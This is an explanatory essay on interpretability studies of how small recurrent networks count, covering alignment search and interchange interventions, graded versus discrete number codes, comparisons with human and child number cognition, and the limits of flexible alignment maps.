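Model stitching, an older method, translates the whole hidden state of one network into a state for another. It is less demanding than Model Alignment Search because the translation needs only one workable state for each behaviour and can draw on activity that the source network doesn't use. Model Alignment Search replaces only part of the target's state, so the new part has to work with the rest. In Multi-Object GRUs, stitching worked almost perfectly even when the translation had only two dimensions.

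GRUs trained on the Multi-Object task from different random starting weights passed this harder test. Swaps between them worked about as well as swaps within one network, and as few as four dimensions were enough. Each network needed its own map, so they didn't use the same units or directions. But these maps can't stretch one part of the code relative to another, so the codes must have had roughly the same shape.

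Number variables were less interchangeable between networks trained on different tasks. Grant trained some GRUs to produce the number of D's modulo 4 (the remainder after division by 4) and others to round it to the nearest multiple of 3. DAS found a numeric variable within each kind of network, but swapping these variables with those in Multi-Object GRUs worked less well, possibly because the tasks require different information. After seven D's, for example, a network that counts modulo 4 needs to produce only three responses, so it doesn't need to keep the 7.

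Another comparison used GRUs trained on arithmetic. Each sequence gave the number of operations, a starting value and then a series of additions and subtractions, such as `B 3 4 + 3 = 7 , + 11 = 18 , - 5 = 13 E`. The networks had to track the current total and the number of operations left. The count from Multi-Object GRUs could be exchanged successfully with the number of operations left, but less successfully with the total. Restricting the totals to the range from 1 to 10, the same as for the operations, improved exchanges with the total, but they were still less successful. The number of operations left falls by 1 at each step, as Count does in the response phase, while the total can jump from 7 to 18. The codes therefore seem to reflect how a network uses a number as well as the number itself, though this conclusion is tentative because there were only a few networks per task.

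### How the count does as a symbol

The count does well on the first test for a symbol, having the same code in every context. Source and target sequences usually contain different mixtures of D1, D2 and D3, so most swaps would fail if each mixture had its own code. About half of the swaps also cross between the two phases. Even if every same-phase swap succeeded, a Count score of 0.946 would require 89 per cent of the cross-phase swaps to succeed too. For the Multi-Object LSTMs, the figure is over 98 per cent.

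There is good evidence that count and phase can be exchanged freely between runs. The swaps combine the count from one run with the phase from another, and the networks usually continue correctly. But every such combination also occurs in ordinary trials, so the swaps don't test whether the networks can handle new combinations. Success on those would be stronger evidence of systematicity.

The causal role of the count is the best supported of the three, because changing the subspace changes the number of responses as the program predicts. However, the altered state may not behave like a natural one. In a later study, Grant and colleagues built a small artificial network in which an intervention produced the expected answer by activating a unit that was inactive for every natural example of that answer. There is no evidence that this happened in the counting networks, but a high IIA alone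 can't rule it out.

Marcus's further question, whether the variable extends to new values, remains largely unanswered. The networks could handle the missing quantities 4, 9, 14 and 17, and in the conference paper Grant and colleagues also validated the swaps on them, so the learned directions worked on sequences that had not been used to find them. But longer sequences pass through the same counts, so these trials had new lengths but no new values of Count.

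In the 2025 study, Grant and colleagues kept every continuation at or below 20. They could test a count above 20 directly by copying a count of 20 into a run that is still in the demonstration phase, then supplying one more D and the trigger. A network that had learned to add 1 to any count would produce 21 responses. A GRU might well produce fewer, because its steps may already be shrinking by the time it reaches 20.

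## Are these variables discrete or graded?

In the Up-Down program, Count can be 7 or 8 but nothing in between. A network's hidden state can change by any amount, so a network that always gives a whole number of responses may still have a count that varies continuously. Grant and colleagues call the networks' number variables "graded" because the success of a swap varies smoothly with the numbers involved.

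If the count were fully discrete, the network would have a separate stable state for each number. After a small disturbance, it would return to the states it normally goes through within a few updates. Its error rate would not depend on which numbers were involved, so replacing 3 with 19 would fail no more often than replacing 3 with 4. If the count were graded, a disturbance could leave it at 7.2, and errors would depend on how large the numbers were and how far apart they were.

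Suppose that a disturbance moves the count $\delta_0$ steps from its correct value, and that each later token multiplies this error by $\lambda$. After $k$ tokens the error is

$$\delta_k = \lambda^k\,\delta_0$$

If $\lambda$ is 0.5, an error of 0.2 falls below 0.01 within five tokens, so the count is effectively discrete. If $\lambda$ is 1, the error stays at 0.2 for the rest of the sequence. The exact ReLU counter that El-Naggar and colleagues analysed has a $\lambda$ of 1, because it keeps its old value unchanged at every step. If something moved it to 3.2, it would go on to 4.2 and 5.2, so a network can count perfectly without having a discrete count.

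### Which swaps fail

Grant and colleagues looked for graded errors in Multi-Object GRUs with 128 units. They took one target sequence for each quantity from 1 to 20 and paired it with source sequences whose quantities went up in steps of 4. Within each pair, they swapped Count for every combination of source and target counts. They repeated the procedure with 1, 4 and 12 further D's before the trigger, for three runs in total.

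Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) fell fairly smoothly as the counts got larger and as the source and target counts got further apart. This is evidence against a fully discrete count, but the test itself could have produced some of the pattern.

One reason is that a swap succeeds only if every determined token is right, so swaps that require many responses are more likely to fail than those that require few, even if the network is equally accurate at every count. Some continuations may also have gone beyond the trained range. The description of this test doesn't mention the limit of 20 that Grant and colleagues applied in the main search, and a count of 15 followed by 12 more D's would reach 27.

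The effect of distance could come from a slightly inaccurate alignment. Suppose the network stores its count along one direction and DAS finds a direction 10 degrees away. Each swap then transfers about 97 per cent of the change in the count. If the two counts differ by 4, the result is wrong by 0.12 of a step, which probably doesn't matter. If they differ by 16, it is wrong by almost half a step, which could easily change the number of responses. Distance is also correlated with size, since two counts can differ by 16 only if one is at least 16.

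It would help to know which wrong numbers the networks produced. A graded code should lead to near misses, such as 11 or 13 responses instead of 12, but Grant and colleagues report only whether each swap succeeded. They also did this analysis only on GRUs. Count swaps in Multi-Object LSTMs fail less than 1 per cent of the time, which leaves little room for a graded effect, so the evidence for graded variables comes mainly from GRUs.

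### Small numbers get more practice

Grant and colleagues point out that the networks' greater experience with small numbers could also be a cause. Each sequence passes through every count of D's up to its total, so every demonstration in training includes a count of 1, but only one in sixteen includes a count of 20.

The imbalance is even greater in the data for DAS, because Grant and colleagues first draw a quantity and then a position in the sequence. Roughly 1,500 of the 10,000 training swaps should therefore have a source count of 1, and fewer than 20 should have a source count of 20. These swaps provide very little evidence about how the network represents its largest counts. Grant and colleagues suggest that uneven practice may explain the errors with large numbers, but they didn't test this.

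Researchers could easily test the DAS part by repeating the search on the same frozen networks with every combination of source and target counts equally common. If the errors became even, the original pattern came from the search, not the networks.

Balancing the task training is harder because the network always passes through small counts on the way to large ones, so no mixture of quantities can make large counts more common than small ones. Researchers could instead weight each step's loss in inverse proportion to how often its count occurs. If large counts still caused more errors after both changes, the likely cause would be the code itself, perhaps because a GRU counter's steps shrink as the count rises.

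A more direct test would be to move the hidden state a fraction of a step along the count direction and measure whether the error disappears over the next few tokens. Researchers could do this at a count of 3 or 4, where the network has had plenty of training.

### How people's number judgements compare

Grant and colleagues compare their result with the well-known distance and size effects in human judgements. For the distance effect, Moyer and Landauer found in *Time Required for Judgements of Numerical Inequality* (1967) that people took longer to choose the larger of two digits when the digits were close in value. The size effect is that people find large numbers harder to compare than small ones that differ by the same amount.

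Both effects would follow if people compared digits using something like the approximate number system, which lets them estimate the size of a crowd without counting it. Cheng and Kibbe (2023) say this system represents a whole set with a single noisy magnitude. How well people can tell two quantities apart depends on their ratio, so 5 and 10 are easier to distinguish than 15 and 20.

The size effect in people resembles the networks' trouble with large counts, but distance has opposite effects, with people doing better when two numbers are far apart and swaps working better when they are close together. A graded code could explain both, since similar states are hard to tell apart but easy to exchange. As with the networks, uneven practice might also explain the human effects. Grant and colleagues cite simulations by Verguts, Fias and Stevens (2005) in which differences in experience were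 enough to produce these effects.

Matching tasks are closer to what the networks do. Gordon concluded that Pirahã speakers did not represent exact quantities above three, but later researchers found that the speakers' performance depended on the task. *Verbal counting and the timing of number acquisition* reports that they succeeded on several exact tasks but had trouble with larger sets and with sets they had to remember.

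da Silva Sinha, Sabino and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical cognition in speakers of an Amazonian language*, also describe what Pitt and colleagues found among the Tsimane' of Bolivia. Some of the Tsimane' speakers could count only to about 20. They did fairly well on simple matching, but on harder tasks they seemed to switch from exact to approximate strategies once the quantity exceeded their own highest count. In their own study, da Silva Sinha and colleagues tested 12 speakers of Awetý, a language with exactly 20 number words. On non-verbal tasks with quantities up to 20, these speakers did about as well as 12 speakers of Brazilian Portuguese.

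Number words therefore seem to help people keep large quantities exact, though they may not be essential. In an Australian study, children whose languages have no words for large exact numbers did as well as English-speaking children, often by using spatial strategies. The networks have no number words either, but unlike Gordon's participants, they were trained extensively on exact matching up to 20.

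### Children and networks that learn to count

Rochel Gelman and Randy Gallistel proposed in 1978 that certain principles guide children's counting. Each item gets exactly one number word, the words always come in the same order, and the last word gives the size of the set. On this view, a child who understands the principles should be able to apply them to any number in their count list.

Grant and colleagues (2024) describe how the evidence became more complicated. Karen Wynn (1992) found that children who succeeded with very small numbers often failed with larger numbers they could recite. Other researchers then proposed that children grasp the principles in a single step and can then handle sets of more than three or four. But Davidson, Eng and Barner (2012) found that children's ability spread gradually from smaller to larger numbers as several related skills improved.

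Fang, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Can a Recurrent Neural Network Learn to Count Things?*, built a network that develops in a similar way. Given a row of blobs, it points to each one from left to right, outputs the next number word each time, and then signals that it has finished. All nine networks they trained eventually counted one to nine blobs without errors.

Some of the networks learned to point at the blobs before learning to count them. These networks mastered sets of up to three first, then sets of four, five and six soon afterwards. Fang and colleagues note that, by a standard test for children, they would have changed from "subset knowers" to "cardinal principle knowers" within about 2,000 training trials, although nothing in the training procedure changed at that point. After first reaching a perfect score, they still occasionally miscounted larger sets, always by one or two.

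We would expect these near misses from a graded system. But practice is a possible explanation here too, because Fang and colleagues showed the networks sets of $N$ blobs with a frequency proportional to $1/N^2$, so a single blob appeared 100 times as often as a set of ten.

A network trained on different tasks developed much more distinct codes for each number. In *Emerging Representations for Counting in a Neural Network Agent* (2020), Sabathiel, McClelland and Solstad trained one network to count objects, count flashes, recite numbers and hand over a requested number of objects. In the part of the network that handled language, the activity for a given number was almost the same across the three tasks that involved counting things, with an average correlation of 0.97. The average correlation between different numbers was −0.09.

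The difference in tasks probably explains much of the contrast with the GRUs. Sabathiel and colleagues' network has to produce a different word for each number, so training makes its codes for 7 and 8 more distinct. A network that follows the Up-Down program only has to detect when its count is 0, so its codes for 7 and 8 can be similar as long as each update changes the count by one step. The comparison is tentative because Sabathiel and colleagues measured correlations and did not swap activity between runs.

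### Graded state machines

The idea that a network can behave discretely without having discrete states goes back to *Graded State Machines* (Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland, 1991). They trained a simple recurrent network with three hidden units to predict the next letter in strings from a small finite automaton. In one test, the trained network accepted all 20,000 valid strings. In another, it sorted 130,000 random strings without a mistake, accepting the 260 valid ones and rejecting the rest.

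The network's hidden states formed groups that matched the states of the automaton. Within each group, however, the states differed slightly depending on the preceding letters, even though those letters did not affect what could come next. In a network with 15 hidden units, these differences were large enough to split most of the groups, yet that network could also recognise the strings perfectly.

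Such traces of the past can be useful. In a second experiment, strings could have at most eight letters, so the possible endings depended on how many letters had already appeared. The network learned to change its prediction based on one extra S five letters earlier. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues called networks of this kind "graded state machines". They can store information that a designer would find awkward to build into a finite automaton, and they don't get stuck when they reach an unfamiliar state.

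A counting network could also be graded in this sense. Its state after D1 D1 D1 might differ slightly from its state after D3 D1 D2, although the count is 3 in both cases. DAS allows for this because the differences can lie outside the block that holds the count. This may also be why the two studies' results on network size seem to conflict. The smaller network's states matched the automaton more closely in 1991, whereas wider GRUs aligned better with the Up-Down program. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues compared whole hidden states, where any extra information blurs the match. DAS needs only a suitable subspace, and a wider network has more room for extra information outside it.

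### Is a noisy symbol still a symbol?

McClelland has long argued that rules and symbols are useful summaries of a continuous system. McClelland (2010) called physical symbol systems of Newell's kind "sometimes useful approximate characterizations" of more basic processes. *Capturing Gradience, Continuous Change, and Quasi-Regularity in Sound, Word, Phrase, and Meaning* (McClelland, 2015) gives many examples from language. *Memory* is somewhere between two syllables and three. *Kept* is an irregular past tense, but it still ends in the *t* that the regular rule would add to *keep*. McClelland also thinks that the meaning of *love* shifts a little with every context, and so disagrees with Fodor and Pylyshyn's claim that it contributes the same meaning to "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John".

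Numbers are a harder case for this view because a count of 7, unlike the meaning of *love*, which may well vary, has to mean the same thing every time or the network will give the wrong number of responses. The GRUs get at least 99 per cent of ordinary trials right, so the Up-Down program describes their normal behaviour very accurately, though it is less accurate about what happens after a swap.

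A defender of classical symbols can reply that every physical symbol is noisy. The voltages in a computer chip vary continuously, but the chip still has bits. In Fodor and Pylyshyn's terms, the noise belongs to the implementation, and the program still explains the behaviour.

This reply works for computers because their circuits restore each voltage to its proper range before small errors can build up. An engineer can therefore predict what the program will do without knowing the exact voltages. If a network's count has no such correction, its errors depend on the exact hidden state, and no one can predict them from the program alone. The disturbance test would therefore help settle this disagreement as well.

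Even if the count were continuous, it could still be a variable. One of Marcus's examples of a variable was a bucket whose value is its water level, which is also continuous. The GRU would, however, lack the sharp separation between values that a digital symbol has.

### Does counting need built-in principles?

The design of Grant and colleagues' task prevents some of the counting errors that Gelman and Gallistel's principles are supposed to prevent, even though nobody built those principles into the networks. Each item arrives as one token, and the network updates its state once per token, so it can't skip an item or count one twice. A child counting toys on a floor, by contrast, has to decide what to count and remember which toys have been counted.

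Fang and colleagues' network had to solve more of this problem, because it could point at the wrong place. It had no special mechanism for counting, but it had a lot of help, since the blobs were always in a row and the teacher moved the network's gaze to the correct blob on half of the training trials. Fang and colleagues chose this arrangement because they think children learn to count partly through guidance from adults. Their result supports the view that a general learning system can learn to count if its surroundings provide enough structure.

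Other models have more structure built in. *Modelling the development of counting* (2021) describes a network with an added memory. After training on selecting 1 to 10 items, the network could select 11 to 15, provided it had a long enough list of count words.

The gradual improvement that Davidson and colleagues found doesn't settle whether children have innate counting principles. Children may learn to count without them, as the networks did, or they may have the principles from the start and need years of practice to apply them reliably to larger sets.

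## Why is the count harder to isolate when one token serves both phases?

In the Multi-Object task, a D token can shift the hidden state in one direction and an R token can reverse the shift. In the Same-Object task, the input is the token C in both phases, so only the hidden state can determine whether the count should rise or fall.

Grant and colleagues found that GRUs and LSTMs could still solve this version. But when they used orthogonal maps to search for variables, interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) differed greatly between the two designs.

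| Program | Variable | GRU, Same-Object | LSTM, Same-Object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up-Down | Count | 0.370 | 0.958 |
| Up-Down | Phase | 0.373 | 0.950 |
| Up-Up | Demo Count | 0.250 | 0.860 |
| Up-Up | Resp Count | 0.402 | 0.801 |

None of the variables fits the GRUs. Phase scores 0.373, which is lower than the roughly 0.5 it would score if the swaps had no effect. At least a quarter of the swaps that should have changed nothing must therefore have disrupted the run.

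The Same-Object LSTMs are puzzling for the opposite reason, because all four variables fit them fairly well. The Multi-Object LSTMs scored only about 0.54 on the Up-Up variables, so the Same-Object LSTMs probably store the original quantity, or the number of responses so far, as well as the count. If they store both of the Up-Up program's counts, a single block could transfer both at once, so their score of 0.958 is weaker evidence for the Up-Down program than the Multi-Object LSTMs' 0.993.

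### The state moves forwards in both phases

Grant and colleagues plotted the first two principal components of one Same-Object GRU. As in the Multi-Object GRU, the state moves along a line during the demonstration and jumps to a parallel line at the trigger. But it lands at the start of the second line and moves in the same direction as before, instead of coming back. Its speed during the response and where it stops both depend on the quantity.

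The GRU's update suggests a reason, though Grant and colleagues didn't test one. The current token adds the term $W x_t$ to the value each unit moves towards, and this term is the same for every C. To reverse the count after the trigger, the hidden state's contribution has to outweigh this term. A GRU can do that, but it can also avoid the reversal by moving its state in the same direction in both phases. It then needs another way to detect that it has produced enough tokens, and one solution is to move at a speed that depends on the quantity.

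If so, the searches may have failed because they looked for the wrong variables. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how much the choice of variable matters. Researchers trained linear probes on a transformer that had learned to predict moves in the board game Othello. Probes for whether a piece was black or white were right only 62 to 75 per cent of the time, but probes for whether it belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent reached 99 per cent.

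Grant and colleagues therefore wrote a third program, Increment-Up, based partly on the GRU's path. Besides Phase, it has a variable called Progress, which moves along an interval from 0 to 20, and one called Increment, which sets the size of the steps. During the demonstration, Progress rises by 1 with each token. At the trigger, the program sets Increment to 1 divided by Progress and returns Progress to 0. Each response token then adds 20 times the Increment, and the program stops when Progress reaches 20. After $r$ responses to a quantity $n$,

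$$\text{Progress} = \frac{20\,r}{n}$$

For a quantity of 5, Progress rises from 1 to 5 in steps of 1 during the demonstration, then goes through 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20 in the response. For a quantity of 10, it rises by 2 at each step of the response instead of 4. The GRU's path is similar, except that its stopping point varied, whereas the program always stops at 20.

With an orthogonal map, Progress reached an IIA of 0.581 in the GRU from the plot. This is higher than the 0.370 average for Count, but it is still low and comes from a single network. The low score may be partly due to the test. After three demonstration tokens and two responses, Progress is 13.33. If an experimenter copies this value into another run's demonstration phase and supplies one more C and the trigger, the program needs 15 responses to reach 20. No ordinary run has 14.33 items, so a network could fail here even if it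 normally did something close to Increment-Up.

### Reading and writing along different directions

Another possibility is that the GRU does have a count and a phase, but doesn't store them at right angles. Suppose that the hidden state has two units and that

$$h = \text{count}\cdot(1, 0) + \text{phase}\cdot(1, 1)$$

The first activity is then the count plus the phase, and the second is the phase alone. Subtracting the second from the first gives the count, which is the same as taking the dot product of the state with $(1, -1)$. To change the count without changing the phase, however, an experimenter has to add a multiple of $(1, 0)$, so the direction used to read the count differs from the direction used to change it.

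An orthogonal swap has to use the same direction for both phases. In the table, the target run is in the response phase with two responses left, and the source run is in the demonstration phase with a count of 5.

| State | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Count | Phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Source | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| After orthogonal swap along (1, −1) | 4.5 | −0.5 | 5 | −0.5 |
| After orthogonal swap along (1, 0) | 5 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
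| After reading along (1, −1) and writing along (1, 0) | 6 | 1 | 5 | 1 |

Swapping along $(1, -1)$ transfers the correct count but lowers the phase to −0.5. Swapping along $(1, 0)$ preserves the phase but gives an incorrect count of 4, because unit 1 contains both the phase and the count. Only the last swap gives the correct count and phase.

The harm from an orthogonal swap depends on scale. If the trigger in this example changed the state by $(10, 10)$, swapping along $(1, -1)$ would change the phase by only 0.15, which might well have no effect on the network's output. An orthogonal map can therefore still score highly when the variables are slightly off a right angle or very different in size.

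Smolensky's unbinding vectors address the same problem. In the tensor example, the subject role was $(1, 0)$, but the vector for reading the subject was $(1, -1)$.

To allow different directions, Grant and colleagues replaced the orthogonal map with a linear alignment function:

$$z = X(h + b)$$

Here $X$ is an invertible matrix and $b$ is a vector that shifts the state. The search learns both from the same counterfactual sequences as before. The shift cancels out of the swap, which becomes

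$$h^{v} = h^{trg} + X^{-1} D X\,(h^{src} - h^{trg})$$

The swap reads along the rows of $X$ that belong to the chosen block and writes along the matching columns of $X^{-1}$. For an orthogonal matrix these are the same directions, because its inverse is its transpose. For the two-unit example, they differ:

$$X = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad X^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

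The first row of $X$ is $(1, -1)$, and the first column of $X^{-1}$ is $(1, 0)$.

Grant and colleagues ensured that $X$ always had an inverse by building it as $(MM^\top + 0.1\,I)\,S$, where $M$ is a learned matrix and $S$ is a diagonal matrix with nonzero diagonal entries. This form covers many invertible matrices, but not all.

Lee and colleagues describe work on language models by Park and others that draws the same distinction, between measuring a concept with a linear probe and changing it by adding a vector. Park and colleagues showed that a suitable inner product, a rule for measuring lengths and angles, unifies the two. A linear alignment function does something similar, since transforming the space with $X$ makes $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$ perpendicular.

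If a task has more features than a network has units, the network has to store some of them at oblique angles to each other to represent them all, which researchers call superposition. In *Temporal Superposition and Feature Geometry of RNNs Under Memory Demands*, Sharma, Proca and colleagues (2026) showed that memory adds to the pressure for directions to overlap. Their networks had to reproduce inputs after a delay, so the hidden state had to represent how long ago each input had arrived as well as what it was. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) gives the number of combinations of feature and age to be represented as $d(\tau + 1)$ for $d$ features and a delay of $\tau$ steps. With two hidden units, the nonlinear networks kept five features when there was no delay, three with a delay of 1, two with a delay of 2, and one with anything longer.

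The shared token is the more obvious explanation for the Same-Object results, because it distinguishes the two tasks. Lack of space is an unlikely explanation, since a GRU with 128 units should have plenty of room for a count and a phase, and the Multi-Object GRUs store them in nearly perpendicular directions.

### Linear maps fit both programs

Linear maps raised the score for Count in Same-Object GRUs from 0.370 to 0.991. The table gives the results for both tasks, first with a block of 16 or 64 dimensions (whichever did better) and then with a single dimension.

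| Variable | Multi-Object, block | Multi-Object, one dimension | Same-Object, block | Same-Object, one dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count | 0.991 | 0.944 | 0.991 | 0.680 |
| Phase | 0.988 | 0.857 | 0.992 | 0.870 |
| Demo Count | 0.917 | 0.758 | 0.974 | 0.507 |
| Resp Count | 0.922 | 0.834 | 0.981 | 0.890 |

Even when the map can read and write along different directions, a single dimension fails to transfer the count about a third of the time in Same-Object GRUs, though it works almost perfectly in Multi-Object GRUs. The Same-Object count therefore doesn't fit on one line. It may follow a curve through several dimensions, which would also make it harder for an orthogonal map to isolate.

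The larger problem is that the Up-Up variables now fit well too. Grant and colleagues write that the GRU scores for these variables are above 95 per cent. That is true of the Same-Object GRUs, but the Multi-Object GRUs scored 0.917 and 0.922. In the LSTMs, all four variables scored about 0.97 or higher on both tasks. The clear preference for Up-Down in the Multi-Object networks has almost disappeared.

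Grant and colleagues conclude only that a linear map can recover distinct Count and Phase variables from the Same-Object GRUs and change them with predictable effects. They don't conclude that these GRUs have such variables in the way the Multi-Object GRUs do. They suggest that both programs fit because Count is the difference between Demo Count and Resp Count.

If a network stores Demo Count and Resp Count separately, a linear map can subtract one from the other to get Count. The map can also write a new Count by changing Demo Count and leaving Resp Count alone.

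It doesn't explain how a network that stores only Count could pass the tests for the other two variables. Suppose an experimenter copies Demo Count from a source run into a target run with four demonstration tokens and one response. If the source run had three demonstration tokens and two responses, the Up-Up program should produce two more responses. If it had five and four, the program should produce four more. Count is 1 in both source runs, so no map could give both answers from Count alone.

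To score above 0.9, the GRUs must therefore retain something else during the response phase. Either the original quantity or the number of responses so far would be enough, because each can be calculated from the other and Count. The network doesn't have to use this extra information, however. Imagine an Up-Down network whose state is

$$h = (\text{count},\; 0.01 \times \text{demo count})$$

and whose later predictions ignore the second number entirely. A linear map can read Demo Count from this faint trace by multiplying it by 100, then write any change in Demo Count along $(1, 0.01)$, which also changes the count that the network does use.

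The target run above has state $(3, 0.04)$, and the source with five demonstration tokens and four responses has state $(1, 0.05)$. The source's Demo Count is one higher than the target's, so the swap adds $(1, 0.01)$ to the target's state and gives $(4, 0.05)$. The network then produces four more responses, as the Up-Up program predicts. With the other source, $(1, 0.03)$, the result is $(2, 0.03)$ and the network produces two more. The map passes both tests even though the network only ever uses Count. An orthogonal map that read the trace would also have to write along it, and that change would have no effect.

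Linear maps thus bring back some of the weakness of probes, because they can pick up information that the network does not use and move it to where it affects the network's behavior. A GRU probably contains such information, since its gates seldom replace an old value completely, and a linear map can amplify even a faint trace.

The single-dimension results suggest that this freedom matters more than block size. In Multi-Object LSTMs, a linear map with one dimension scored 0.949 for Resp Count, while an orthogonal map with a larger block scored 0.537. The same linear map scored lower for Count, at 0.924, even though the orthogonal results clearly favour the Up-Down program in these networks.

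In the Same-Object GRU that Grant and colleagues plotted, the original quantity visibly affects the speed and stopping point of the path. This doesn't establish that the network uses the quantity, but experimenters could test that by taking two response-phase states with the same Count but different original quantities and swapping only the part that distinguishes them. If the number of remaining responses stayed the same, the network would not be using the extra information.

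Linear maps don't fit every program equally well. Progress in the Increment-Up program scored 72.2 per cent with a linear map in a Multi-Object GRU and 89.4 per cent in a Same-Object GRU, both lower than Count. Grant and colleagues use this as a control to show that linear maps don't automatically score high. The control is fairly weak because it covers one network per task and includes swaps to quantities that never occur normally. Still, Progress fits the Same-Object GRU, whose path suggested it, much better than it fits the Multi-Object GRU.

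There is also an algebraic reason to think that Increment-Up is incomplete. Under that program, the number of responses left is

$$n - r = n\left(1 - \frac{\text{Progress}}{20}\right)$$

which multiplies the quantity by a function of Progress. If the GRU stored only these two values, each along its own direction, a linear map couldn't calculate their product. The score of 0.991 for Count suggests that the state also contains something closer to the count itself, perhaps in dimensions that the plot of two principal components doesn't show.

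### When several values share a direction

A linear map can't separate values that lie along exactly the same direction. Csordás and colleagues found that their smallest GRUs encode values this way, scaling them by position. They call this an "onion representation" because the network has to peel off one token to reach the next.

They built a toy version in which each token has a vector, and each position shrinks that vector by a further factor of 0.4. Let A be $(1, 0)$ and B be $(0, 1)$. The sequence A B B becomes

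$$(1, 0) + 0.4\,(0, 1) + 0.16\,(0, 1) = (1,\; 0.56)$$

The first number is larger, so the network outputs A. It then receives A as its next input and subtracts it, which leaves $(0, 0.56)$. The network outputs B and subtracts 0.4 from the second number, which leaves $(0, 0.16)$, so it outputs the final B. This works because the factor is below 0.5, so the later tokens combined never outweigh the current one.

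Changing the second token from B to A would add $0.4 \cdot (1, -1)$ to the state, and changing the third would add $0.16 \cdot (1, -1)$. Any subspace that contains one of these changes also contains the other, so a swap can't replace the second token by itself.

Csordás and colleagues therefore designed a different intervention. They learned a vector $e$ for each token and a set of scales $s_j$ for each position $j$, with a separate scale for every unit, and replaced a token by computing

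$$h' = h + s_j \circ (e_{\text{new}} - e_{\text{old}})$$

This intervention usually worked in the smallest networks, but it worked in only 21 per cent of cases when the researchers fixed the parameters that let the scales adapt to position.

The behavior of the gates is consistent with this explanation. In a GRU with 1,024 units, individual update gates closed sharply at different times, so different units held different tokens. In a GRU with 64 units, all the gates closed gradually together, so later tokens entered the state at smaller magnitudes. The smaller network also had less room to give each combination of position and token its own code. Nine positions and 30 kinds of token make 270 combinations, but a network that codes position by magnitude needs to distinguish only 30 directions, one for each kind of token.

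Networks of intermediate size often stored pairs of neighbouring tokens. With 256 units, swapping the subspaces for pairs worked 97 per cent of the time, far more often than swapping the subspaces for single tokens. After such a network outputs a token, it can find the pair that starts with that token and output the second member. Rumelhart and McClelland's verb network also coded each sound with its neighbours, but its designers chose that code, whereas these GRUs learned theirs.

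In the 64-unit GRUs that used the onion code, a linear probe recovered the whole sequence 1 per cent of the time and a small nonlinear network 4 per cent. A probe that removed one token at a time, as the GRU does, recovered it 97 per cent of the time. The hidden state contained the information, but a probe that read every position at once couldn't separate the layers.

The onion intervention also worked about 95 per cent of the time in GRUs with 512 and 1,024 units, even though these networks have a separate subspace for each position. Csordás and colleagues think it worked because the learned scales can imitate the larger networks' gates closely enough. A flexible intervention can therefore succeed on networks that work in different ways, as with linear maps and the two counting programs.

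They present the onion code as a counterexample to the strong linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks represent all their features as directions. Lee and colleagues list several others, including language models that arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weaker hypothesis, that networks represent some features as directions, is compatible with all of these cases.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) can work with a count stored as a magnitude, since a swap can replace one magnitude with another. Isolating the count becomes difficult only if another variable shares its direction. For example, a network could represent a count of 3 as 3 in the demonstration phase and as 103 in the response phase. No linear map could then exchange the count without also exchanging the phase. The Same-Object GRUs can't be using such a code, because linear maps do separate the two variables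 in them. Separating the variables in a network that did use it would require a nonlinear map, which would be open to the doubts that *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* raises about unrestricted maps.

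## Does a successful alignment prove that the network runs the program?

A successful alignment does not by itself prove that the network runs the program. A high interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) shows that experimenters can control the network as if it had the program's variables, but the network might normally work in some other way. The strength of the evidence depends on how wide a range of maps the search allowed, and on whether the swaps worked through the parts of the network that normally do the counting.

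### With an unrestricted map, every program fits

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues proved that a perfect alignment exists between any algorithm and any network, provided that the map can be any invertible function and five assumptions hold:

1. The possible inputs are countable, meaning that someone could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. Finite strings of tokens are countable.
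2. Different inputs never produce the same activity in a layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
3. In every layer, there is some activity that leads to each possible output.
4. The network has room for the algorithm, with a separate unit for each variable, in the right order of computation, and at least one spare unit in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

The main idea is easiest to see with a program that has a single variable $V$. Because every input $x$ has its own hidden state, a map can give that state two new coordinates, the program's value $V(x)$ and a label $\ell(x)$ that no other input shares. A swap from source $s$ into target $b$ then produces

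$$\big(V(s),\ \ell(b)\big)$$

If the two values of $V$ are equal, this is the target's ordinary state, and the network gives its ordinary answer, which is correct because the network solves the task. If they differ, no input produces this combination, so whoever builds the map can match it to a hidden state that leads to the program's predicted answer, and such a state always exists. The full proof works through the network layer by layer and uses the spare units to record earlier variables.

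Such a map is essentially a lookup table that contains the program's answers, and the network only has to be able to produce them. Sutter and colleagues call this a form of extreme overfitting.

They also showed that training can find very flexible maps of this kind, using reversible residual networks, which are nonlinear but have an exact inverse. On the task with two pairs of objects from the first test of distributed alignment search (DAS), these maps reached an IIA of over 80 per cent in a small network with random weights. In trained networks, orthogonal maps did much worse in the third layer than in earlier ones, which seemed to show where the variables were. With the flexible maps, this difference disappeared because the IIA was almost perfect in every layer.

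Their other main experiment used Pythia, a family of language models. In a typical sentence, Juana and Kristi find a mango, Kristi gives it to someone, and the model has to supply "Juana". The program's one variable records which name is repeated. Flexible maps scored 100 per cent in randomly initialised models of every size tested, from 31 million to 410 million parameters, even though these models don't meet the theorem's assumption that the network solves the task. A perfect score with a flexible enough map is therefore compatible with a network that has learned nothing. An eight-layer map also fitted the largest model almost perfectly at every stage of training, although the model only began to learn the task at about step 3,000.

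### Which maps count as evidence?

The theorem guarantees that a map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues tested the Pythia maps on names that had not appeared in training, the IIA was low. In the two-pairs task, flexible maps also scored only about 50 per cent for a program that stored the first object, probably because the maps were too small.

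Philosophers had a similar debate long before DAS. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that if any mapping is allowed, implementing a computation is trivial for a physical system. David Chalmers and others replied that the mapping must also preserve causal structure. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger and colleagues point out that the new theorem defeats this reply unless the mapping is restricted in some way.

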